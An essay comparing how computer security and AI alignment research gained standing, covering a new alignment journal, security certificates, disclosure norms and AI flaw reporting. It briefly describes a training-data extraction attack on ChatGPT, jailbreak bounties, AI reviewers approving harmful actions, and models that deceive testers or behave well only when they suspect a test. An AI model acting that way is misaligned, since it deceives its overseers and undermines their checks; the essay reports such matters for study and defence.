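An example from the ODYSSEY trial shows why it is useful to read a reviewer's explanation alongside a paper's abstract. In its abstract, a paper presenting a mathematical model of AI progress reported that general abilities appear abruptly once a system is large enough. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, explained that the model works out the best use of a fixed capacity and that nothing in it learns. He also wrote that it was unclear which parameter values were realistic. A funder who read only the abstract could easily have taken the result for a discovery about real AI systems.

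Authors have some power to soften criticism, because they can withdraw a paper if they can't accept the summary, and editors will try hard to find wording that both sides accept. Even so, a reader learns much more from a signed page of caveats than from knowing only that a committee accepted the paper.

### A claim that survives the model

The Alignment Journal's main rule is that a submission's central claim must still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappears. The examples in its statement of scope include a theorem, a proof that something is impossible, and a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". That last condition would rule out the kind of claim that Herley and van Oorschot complained was so common in computer security, one that could never be refuted.

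*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, one of the first papers under review, shows what the rule favours. It examines when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI system's actions even though none of the reviewers shares the user's aims. Suppose an action saves a company x in time and y in money, measured on the same scale, so the company gains x + y. Reviewer A gives too much weight to time and scores the action 3x − y, while reviewer B gives too much weight to money and scores it 3y − x. Each approves any action it scores at zero or above.

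A would approve an action with x = 1 and y = −2, which leaves the company worse off. But the company's gain is half of each reviewer's score added together:

x + y = ½(3x − y) + ½(3y − x).

If both reviewers approve, neither score is negative, so the company can't lose. A rule that allowed one disapproval would be unsafe here, because A alone could then get the bad action through.

The paper's general result is that a panel that tolerates k disapprovals is safe exactly when, after any k reviewers are removed, the user's gain is still a weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' scores, with no negative weights, plus a term that is never negative. This assumes that reviewers vote honestly. If they vote strategically, a rule that tolerates disapprovals can lead to harmful approvals even when every reviewer is individually aligned. The paper includes experiments with existing AI models, but the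 theorem doesn't depend on those models.

The rule excludes a great deal of current research. Editors reject the following kinds of work without sending them to reviewers:

- benchmarks and datasets;
- measurements of what a model can do or tends to do, if they come with no theoretical or conceptual advance;
- descriptions of what researchers found inside a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish;
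- training methods that the authors judge mainly by performance;
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory.

The journal is also unlikely, for now, to review papers on governance, the social effects of AI or security engineering.

Such a rule makes sense because companies replace their models every few months, so a paper on one model's behavior may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. But O'Brien and colleagues found that specialists ranked better tests for dangerous abilities among the most valuable work, and the rule would exclude a new test without a theory behind it. In the statement of scope, the editors also welcome "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems". It is unclear whether they would consider Anthropic's experiment on training a model in faulty environments in scope, and they will probably have to decide such cases one at a time.

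### Editors, money and first submissions

Eight senior editors decide what the journal publishes. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Andrew Saxe of University College London, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees at independent alignment organisations. The seven advisers include Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in mathematics in 2026, and Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, who have both led safety work for governments. These editors and advisers make the journal look credible to outsiders, but some also have ties to the companies whose systems its authors will discuss. Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Tsimerman works on safety at OpenAI. The journal will need strict rules on conflicts of interest, which its founders had not settled as of April.

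The journal's funding is less secure than its board. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which also backs the Alignment Project, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added some support, and NTT Research contributed in kind. A non-profit called Principles of Intelligence runs the journal until the journal can become independent. By contrast, the IEEE backed the Oakland symposium from the start, and as a large professional society it doesn't need to find a new donor every year.

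On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit a paper to the journal. That day its website listed four papers under review, all invited by the editors, who had filled three of the nine places for reviewers. Besides the paper on panels, the four included a model of what happens when an AI system pursues an imperfect version of human values, and a critical review of proposals for controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The website listed no published papers, so readers can so far judge the journal only by its plans and its people.

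### How far apart safety and ethics are

Whether a venue helps the field's standing depends partly on who reads it. AI ethics researchers study harms such as biased decisions, and many see AI safety as a distraction that takes money and attention from people AI already hurts. Some AI safety engineers reply that demands for justice are too vague to build into a system.

Roytburg and Miller measured how much this dispute separates the two groups. They drew up 114 search terms for safety and 102 for ethics, then used a language model to discard papers that matched only by accident. This left 2,874 papers with only safety terms, 2,959 with only ethics terms and 609 with both. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had co-written one.

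Their main result is that 83.1 percent of the links join authors in the same camp. They also found that only 16.9 percent of pairs with one author from each camp were within five steps of each other, where each step links two authors who share a paper. For comparison, they randomly reassigned the camp labels on the same network, and the figure was 21.5 percent.

The divide is real, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. The study stresses that cross-camp contact depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure is 52.9 percent even with random labels, so most of this concentration comes from the general structure of co-author networks rather than the split between safety and ethics. Just over half of the authors in the network had also used terms from both lists, which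 suggests that many people move between the subjects even if few papers combine them. People who never write together may still read one another's work.

The Alignment Journal may widen this gap. It accepts moral philosophy and has the philosopher Seth Lazar as an editor, but it mostly leaves the social effects of AI to others. The founders' practical defence is that a new journal can review well only in subjects where it has good editors.

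Outsiders have objected more to how the safety community decides what to believe. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined four ways the community produces and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that overlapping groups concerned with effective altruism (a movement to do good as efficiently as possible) and the risk of human extinction had formed a community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. They also argued that the community's moral convictions had become hard to separate from its claims to knowledge.

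A close community with strong convictions can still be right, and the early computer security researchers were also a close community. But an outsider has little way of telling whether a popular forum post is correct or just agrees with what its readers already believe. The journal's founders more or less concede this when they complain that forums lack review an outsider can interpret. Using reviewers from statistics or economics would answer much of this criticism, but it will apply to the journal as well if the same few hundred people write, review and fund the papers.

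### How often experts agree

A journal can only apply standards that its reviewers share. Reviewers can agree fairly easily on whether a proof is correct, but the Alignment Journal also requires that a paper be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, which is a matter of taste.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, it compares the one a model preferred with the one experts chose. The best model matched the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for a human expert.

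Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 77 percent is only a little more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Experts clearly share some idea of good alignment research, but they would still disagree on nearly one comparison in four, enough to make a borderline paper's fate depend heavily on who reviews it. The estimate is rough because 92 pairs is a small sample, and people may agree more about a finished paper than about a proposal. Older fields have the same trouble, as shown by the Oakland organisers' worry about rejecting good papers by chance. The public summaries should help, since readers can see what the reviewers valued and disagree with it.

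The result is also a warning about relying on AI for reviewing. The journal lets authors and reviewers use AI models freely, and the models are very good at finding errors in a proof. They seem much worse at deciding which work is worth doing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

### Too many papers

Authors can make their work available without a journal by posting it on arXiv, a free server where most AI researchers put their papers before review. The Alignment Journal requires its authors to use arXiv or a similar server. arXiv's operators reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, the operators limited each person to two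 submissions a month, which they called a stopgap in response to AI.

The limit did not reduce total submissions. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported 42,152 in October, a record at the time. Few alignment researchers write more than two papers a month, so the limit should hardly affect them. The volume of papers matters more. When anyone can produce a plausible manuscript in an afternoon, readers can learn little about an author from a posted paper, and they need somebody they trust to tell them what deserves their time. A well-run journal is therefore more valuable than it would have been in 2018, but it is also harder to run, because the same authors can send it their manuscripts.

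### A separate venue or the mainstream

Submitting alignment research to a general conference has several advantages. Its readers include people who build AI systems and may use the result, and hiring committees in any computer science department know what an acceptance there means. Acceptance by reviewers with no stake in alignment is also better evidence of the wider discipline's respect than any recognition from within the field.

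Those reviewers may reward the wrong things. They can assess a method that raises a score on a familiar benchmark more easily than a careful argument that nobody can supervise a certain kind of system. Researchers who need acceptances will therefore tend to choose problems with familiar benchmarks. The field could then become respectable by neglecting some of its most important questions, as computer security did when it spent years on labels for classified files.

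Cryptographers benefited from founding the Crypto conference, but they didn't rely on it for recognition, because their best results also counted as theoretical computer science. A theorem about AI systems could likewise gain recognition outside alignment if economists or statisticians want to use it in their own work. That recognition would be harder to get for a forecast of how a superhuman AI system might deceive its makers.

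An author can't publish the same paper in the Alignment Journal and at a conference, but the journal will consider a much-expanded version of a conference paper if it contains substantial new results or insights. Adding omitted proofs isn't enough. A doctoral student could therefore publish a first result at NeurIPS and develop the full theory for the journal. This seems the safest course for someone who needs a university job, but the journal will gain prestige slowly if it gets only longer versions of papers that are already known.

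The editors plan to give awards to outstanding papers so that they can accept a fair number and still single out the best. They acknowledge that this would give control over much of the prestige to editors, whose choices authors can't easily appeal. A new journal's awards also carry only as much prestige as the papers that win them. Established professors, including several on the board, are best placed to supply strong papers, but they could publish them anywhere and no longer need the credit.

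## Certificates, degrees and bug finders in both fields

A paper at the Oakland symposium can help someone get a university post, but most people who work in computer security never write one. They look after the systems of banks, hospitals and government departments. The managers who hire them usually can't judge their skill directly, so they came to rely on degrees, professional certificates and records of finding flaws in other people's systems.

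Such evidence was worth little while there were few jobs. Spafford recalls in *One View of A Critical National Need* (1997) that most job offers for security graduates used to come from the government and companies that supplied the military. Then businesses went online, and by 1996 and 1997 companies were offering new master's graduates from Spafford's laboratory at Purdue about $70,000 a year and new doctoral graduates almost $100,000. An assistant professor in computing could expect about $67,900 for twelve months' work, so a student could earn more by leaving with a master's degree than by staying to become a professor.

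### Sixteen doctorates in five years

On 11 February 1997, Spafford testified about education at a House of Representatives hearing on computer security. The chair introduced him as the founder of the world's largest academic group in the field (U.S. Congress, *1997 Congressional Hearings*, 1997). Spafford's paper of that year counts 16 doctorates awarded for security research in five years by the four American universities with dedicated security centres. Over the same period, universities in the United States and Canada awarded about 5,500 doctorates in computing as a whole. Only three of the 16 security graduates went into academic careers.

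Spafford acknowledged that other universities also produced a few specialists, so the true total was higher. It is more worrying that only three stayed in universities, because a field can't train more doctoral students without more professors. Spafford proposed scholarships, awards for graduates who took teaching posts, and long-term support for the existing centres. He thought $20–25 million a year would probably pay for all of it.

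The number of new security doctorates rose slowly. The written *Statement of Eugene H. Spafford* for a 2001 House hearing put the combined output of 23 universities at fewer than seven a year. Many of the professors spent much of their time teaching basic computing courses because their departments were short of staff. A few years later, when Spafford was serving on the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, Government Technology's *Guarding Information* reported his estimate that the whole country produced fewer than 100 a year, about 15 of them at Purdue.

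### A title without money

In 1999 the NSA began designating universities as Centers of Academic Excellence, starting with seven. One was the University of California at Davis, where Matt Bishop taught. In *Academia and Education in Information Security* (2000), Bishop complained that the designation brought no support and no benefit except the right to mention it. The NSA had never promised more, but it hoped the centres would attract recruits and encourage research.

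The title became more useful once other funders took notice of it. According to CAE Community, the website of the designated institutions, more than 400 institutions now hold the title, which allows them to compete for grants and apply to the main federal scholarship programme. Cole (2026), in *University of Virginia Earns Renewal of Prestigious NSA Cybersecurity Research Designation*, explains that to keep the title, a research centre must report its performance every year and go through a full renewal every five years.

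Not all of the four hundred centres are research groups. NSA's *National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity* lists separate designations for defence, operations and research, and a college can earn the defence designation by teaching a two-year degree or a certificate course.

The NSF and the government's personnel office run the scholarship programme, CyberCorps, which dates from 2000, although the NSF counts from 2001. It pays for a student's degree, and the student then works for the government for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* (2025) puts the number of participants so far at 4,000 to 5,000.

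CyberCorps did more for the government's workforce than for research. Spafford warned in 2001 that it didn't address the shortage of doctorates, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that people with doctorates make up less than 2 percent of the federal cyber workforce. Most employers needed people who could run secure systems. A programme built around those needs will mostly train practitioners, so a field that also wants researchers has to fund them separately.

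The scholarships also depend on the government continuing to hire. In 2025 federal agencies froze hiring and withdrew job offers, and the White House proposed cutting the programme's budget by 65 percent. Students who can't find a qualifying job within 18 months must repay the grant as a loan, often more than $100,000. More than 200 students organised to seek a remedy. The same article cites an estimate of 500,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs in the United States, but working for a private company doesn't satisfy the scholarship's terms.

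### The CISSP

Many security staff have no degree in the subject. The best-known credential for them is the Certified Information Systems Security Professional, or CISSP. In November 1988, the same month as the Morris worm, a computer security group within the Data Processing Management Association brought together several organisations that wanted a common certificate, independent of any manufacturer. In 1989 they formed a non-profit consortium, now called ISC2, which spent several years agreeing on what a security professional should know and launched the CISSP in 1994.

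The exam is mostly multiple choice and covers eight areas, including risk management, network security, access control, and software development security. A candidate also needs an endorsement from someone ISC2 has certified and five years of paid work in at least two of the areas, though a degree can replace one year. Holders must complete regular further training to keep the certificate. More than 150,000 people held it by 2022.

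The American military did a great deal to make such certificates valuable. From 2005 the Defense Department required people in many security jobs to hold a certificate from an approved list that included the CISSP. This was a large gain in standing, if a credential counts when someone outside the field demands it. The department still ties certificates to jobs. *DOW Opens Applications for Cyber Apprenticeship Program* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the department's new apprentices will earn industry certificates and qualify for civilian cyber posts. The department closed applications early after more than 15,000 people applied, according to *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000* (Graham, 2026).

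Critics say the CISSP measures recall. Suppose candidates have to name the rule of the Bell–LaPadula model that a program breaks when it copies a Secret file into an unclassified one. A candidate who has memorised "no writing down" will get the mark, but might see no problem with McLean's System Z, which satisfies all the model's rules but protects nothing.

Bishop's distinction between training and education helps explain the disagreement. Training teaches people to carry out a procedure, which they can do without knowing why it works. A doctorate teaches them to find the general problem behind a particular one. Bishop did not rank one above the other. A university hiring a professor should choose the person with the doctorate, but a chief executive facing a break-in needs someone with the right training.

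On this view, a broad exam is a reasonable check that a manager knows the vocabulary and has come across the main ideas, and the work requirement adds some evidence of experience. The exam is poor evidence that someone can find a flaw nobody has described before. Another certificate, the OSCP, tests that ability more directly by giving candidates almost 24 hours to break into computers on a practice network and then a day to write a report.

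The historian Rebecca Slayton is more sceptical of certification. In *The Shadow of Cybersecurity Expertise*, a Human Centered podcast interview, she says that the spread of certificates looks more like people learning to make a lot of money from certification than like the usual growth of a profession. Doctors and lawyers have one main route into practice, and the law bars people who haven't taken it. In security, rival organisations sell competing certificates, and anyone may practise without one.

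### Hackers who became experts

On 19 May 1998, seven members of a Boston hacker group called the L0pht testified before a Senate committee under aliases such as Mudge, Weld Pond and Space Rogue. They told the senators that any of them could make the Internet unusable within 30 minutes by interfering with how networks pass traffic to one another. None of them had to show a degree or certificate. The group was known for publishing flaws in commercial software and a program that cracked Windows passwords, and anyone who doubted its skill could try the program.

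The L0pht's members soon had conventional careers. In January 2000 the group joined a new security consultancy, @stake. Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, later managed research programmes at DARPA, and Chris Wysopal, known as Weld Pond, co-founded a company that tests software for flaws.

Slayton finds it odd that hackers prove their worth by breaking into a system and then ask for money to fix it, when a doctor wouldn't show skill by breaking a patient's arm. Nobody can prove a system secure, so experts who can't demonstrate their own success can at least show that someone else's system fails.

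This gives experts a reason to make the danger look large. Slayton points out that the security industry profits from its failures, because each break-in makes customers willing to pay more. Around 2000, a loose "anti-security" movement of hackers accused the industry of spreading fear, profiting from hackers' unpaid work and publishing flaws that criminals could use. Some of its members also wanted to keep their secret ways into other people's computers.

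### Rules for publishing flaws

A hacker who found a flaw could tell the manufacturer privately, but might hear nothing back. Dan Farmer, another witness at the 1997 House hearing, found a serious problem with the White House's website while surveying the security of well-known sites. He wrote to the system's manager, explaining that he was a security researcher, and never got a reply.

The alternative was to publish flaws, as people did from 1993 on a public mailing list called Bugtraq. This put pressure on manufacturers but also informed attackers. Over time, most researchers settled on telling the manufacturer first and publishing after a deadline.

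| Policy | Year | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy, by a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy | 2000 | Five working days for the manufacturer to reply |
| CERT | 2000 | 45 days from the report to publication |
| Google's Project Zero, a team of bug finders | 2014 | 90 days for the manufacturer to issue a repair |

People still disagree about whether publishing security flaws does more good than harm. Andrew Stewart's history, *A Vulnerable System*, treats it as a terrible idea. Rik Farrow, who reviewed the book for USENIX in 2021, liked most of it but argued that publicity has often been the only thing that made companies improve their software. The slow repairs that GAO found after the Morris worm support his argument. Giving companies a deadline before publication addresses part of Stewart's objection, since a company that acts in time can protect its customers before attackers read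 about the flaw.

Bug finders also faced legal threats. American law made unauthorised access to a computer a crime but, as Slayton notes, never penalised suppliers for selling insecure products. A 1998 copyright law then restricted getting round technical locks on software. Spafford told Congress in 2001 that companies had threatened professors with lawsuits for publishing their findings, and that he and others had cut back their research on computer forensics because they feared being arrested or sued. The government did not approve a copyright exemption for good-faith security research until 2015, and the Justice Department waited until 2022 to tell prosecutors not to charge such researchers under the main hacking law.

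Many companies had begun to pay people who reported security flaws in their software, a reward called a bug bounty. Netscape offered bounties for flaws in a test version of its web browser in 1995, and Google started a large programme in 2010. Firms such as HackerOne, founded in 2012, now run bounties for other organisations and publish rankings of the people who find the most flaws. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited hackers to attack some of its public websites. They found 138 valid flaws and earned about $75,000, or about $540 per flaw.

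A bug bounty gives an outsider income, legal permission and a public record without requiring a degree. But the company decides which findings count, so a finder who exposes a weakness outside the programme's rules may get neither payment nor protection.

### How people enter alignment research

People usually enter alignment through a fellowship. MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) started in the winter of 2021–22 and has trained several hundred people, each of whom spends about three months on a research project with an experienced mentor. Anthropic started a fellowship in 2024. Fellows finish with a piece of research and a recommendation from someone employers know, which is closer to a hacker's record of published flaws than to the CISSP.

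Some doctoral students also work on alignment. King's College London and Imperial College London have run a publicly funded doctoral centre for safe and trusted AI since 2019, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity, funds doctoral fellowships on catastrophic risks from AI. Repeating Spafford's 1997 count for alignment would be difficult because most of these students are in ordinary machine-learning groups, and supervisors differ on which theses count as alignment and which as reliability.

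Universities struggle to compete for people, as they did in 1997. The leading AI companies pay far more than a professor earns and have better models to study. Students who leave for these companies can still do excellent research, but they will not train the next group of doctoral students. Spafford's proposal for awards that a graduate can use only in a teaching post would suit alignment funders well, especially since Coefficient Giving has more money than good projects to fund.

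Commercial certificates have started to appear in fields close to AI alignment. The International Association of Privacy Professionals introduced one for AI governance in 2024. In 2025 ISACA, a professional body for auditors and security managers, added one in AI security management, open only to people who already hold the CISSP or ISACA's own security certificate. These certificates cover laws, risk assessments and the protection of AI systems from attack. An employer can reasonably ask for them when hiring someone to oversee a company's chatbots, but holding one is almost no evidence that a person could tell if a model was deceiving its testers.

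No certificate in alignment itself has succeeded, because employers have little use for one. Most alignment researchers work for a few AI companies, government institutes and non-profits, whose staff can read an applicant's papers and set a practical test. A hospital hiring a security manager in 1998, by contrast, had no one who could judge the candidates, so an exam marked by somebody else was useful. An alignment certificate will become useful only if thousands of ordinary organisations have to employ someone responsible for how their AI systems behave, as new laws or insurers might require.

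The small number of employers also makes alignment researchers vulnerable. A security specialist who falls out with one bank can apply to another, but a researcher who publishes an embarrassing flaw in a leading company's model may offend one of the few employers that offer such work, and a certificate wouldn't change this.

### The government's new AI credentials

The American government is already adding AI to its security credentials. In spring 2026 the CyberCorps scholarship program became CyberAICorps. CyberScoop's *Trump officials are steering a cybersecurity scholarship program toward AI* quotes an email in which officials wrote that students enrolling now "will not be employable" in two or three years without a significant background in AI. This upset some of the roughly 300 current scholars, one of whom said almost all of their universities had actively discouraged them from using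 AI.

Under the new rules in NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, a student may specialise in security, with at least four courses in security and two in AI, or in AI, with the numbers reversed. The NSF will support up to 25 projects a year, with up to $2.5 million for each scholarship project, and announced the first awards in July. CAE Community's *The National CAE in Cybersecurity Program* describes a matching new designation in the NSA's programme for colleges that already hold one in cyber defence or operations. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that a senior Pentagon official has called AI a "fundamental requirement" in training cybersecurity staff.

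The scholarship rules cover the use of AI in security work and "the security and resilience of AI systems themselves", but don't mention alignment. A course on supervising an AI system as an untrusted insider could still fit that description, and students could take it towards a qualification the government already recognises. Alignment researchers who teach at these universities would probably achieve more by offering such a course than by trying to set up a separate credential. The risk is that the course would gradually shift its focus to outside attackers, since most graduates will find work in that area.

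### Reporting a flaw in an AI model

In the summer of 2023, researchers found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it would eventually stop and print pieces of its training data, including people's names and contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published in November, after the 90-day wait customary in software security. But AI companies had no agreed procedure for receiving such a report or for warning other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

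Shayne Longpre of MIT and a large group of specialists in security, law and machine learning proposed one in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). It has three parts:

- Finders would use a standard report giving the system and version, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and whom it might harm, and would follow agreed rules while testing.
- Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise a legal safe harbour, meaning that they would not sue or ban someone who had followed the rules.
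- A shared centre would pass each report to every developer, user and authority that it concerned.

The safe harbour matters because a company's terms of use often forbid the behaviour a tester needs to provoke. Somebody checking whether a model will help to make a weapon has to ask for that help, and the company may close their account. Longpre and colleagues argued in an earlier paper, published in 2024, that this discourages independent testing, and several hundred people signed a letter in support.

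Reports of flaws in AI models are harder to handle than reports of software bugs. A buffer overflow either exists or doesn't, and a programmer can usually remove it. A model may give dangerous advice once in a thousand attempts, the company may not agree that the advice is dangerous, and further training may reduce the problem without eliminating it. A finder therefore has to report how often the failure occurs as well as give an example. A fixed disclosure deadline also works less well, because there may be no complete fix to wait for.

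Companies have adopted parts of the proposal, some of them before Longpre's group made it. The bug bounty OpenAI opened in 2023 covered ordinary security flaws but excluded tricks that make a model say something forbidden. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats a model's safeguards on many dangerous subjects. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for one that defeated its safeguards on biology. Both jailbreak programmes were only for people the company had selected, and OpenAI's participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt.

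Most of these rewards were for defeating a safeguard, which is a security problem. A bounty for misalignment, such as a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, is harder to offer because a judge would need to establish why the model did what it did. The shared centre would be the most useful part of the proposal for alignment, since several developers' models may fail in the same way. No single company can adopt that part alone, but the small office that developers need for reporting incidents could also serve as the centre.

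An outsider who finds serious flaws in AI models can therefore earn some money and a reputation, as the L0pht's members did. But the L0pht could buy the software it attacked, whereas the most revealing tests of a frontier model still need the company's help. A safe harbour protects testers from lawsuits but doesn't give them more access to the model.

### When AI does the research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic used AI agents as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models that anyone can download. Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

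AI makes some evidence of skill less informative. In a typical fellowship project, the mentor suggests a problem with a clear measure of success, and the fellow spends three months trying to improve the score. If an agent can do that better than experienced people, a good score is mainly evidence that the fellow had access to the agent. Bug finders have a similar problem. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty after too many people sent in worthless reports written by AI. Exams that test recall are even less informative, since a model can answer the questions.

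Spafford thinks the security field will survive AI. In CERIAS's *After the Buggy Whip*, written in July 2026, he compares the change to the end of horse transport in New York, when road building, car repair and traffic engineering replaced stables and whip makers. He expects AI to disrupt penetration testing first, the business of breaking into customers' systems to find their weaknesses. He describes much of that work as cleaning up after manufacturers who keep shipping predictable defects. He expects more work in security architecture, forensics, defence against deception, and formal verification.

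Spafford's prediction about penetration testing fits the Anthropic study: in both, AI does best where people already know what kind of failure they are looking for. But his essay also assumes language models are poor at reasoning about things nobody has written down, and the agents' success against the 28 researchers counts against that. The history of transport is also less comforting than he suggests. The carriage makers found other work, but the horses didn't, because a car could do nearly everything people had kept them for. Whether security and alignment researchers fare more like the carriage makers or the horses depends on how much of their work AI will remain unable to do.

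For now, people seem to be better than AI agents at choosing the problem. Somebody had to decide that deception and sycophancy were worth reducing, and find a way to measure them, before the agents could start. In the *TASTE* experiment, the best model matched experts' choices between research proposals less often than another expert would, which also suggests that judgement is still scarce. That strengthens the case for credentials that show judgement and weakens the case for those that show knowledge or persistence.

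Judgement is very hard to certify because an examiner can't mark it fairly when experts often disagree. Employers are likely to rely on recommendations from people they trust, which works well inside a small community but badly for a capable stranger in another country. A fellowship could give such a stranger a better chance by asking each fellow to write down, before starting, which problem matters most, why, and what result would change their mind. Outsiders could compare those statements with what the field had learned two or three years later. This test would still work if an AI system had done all the experiments.
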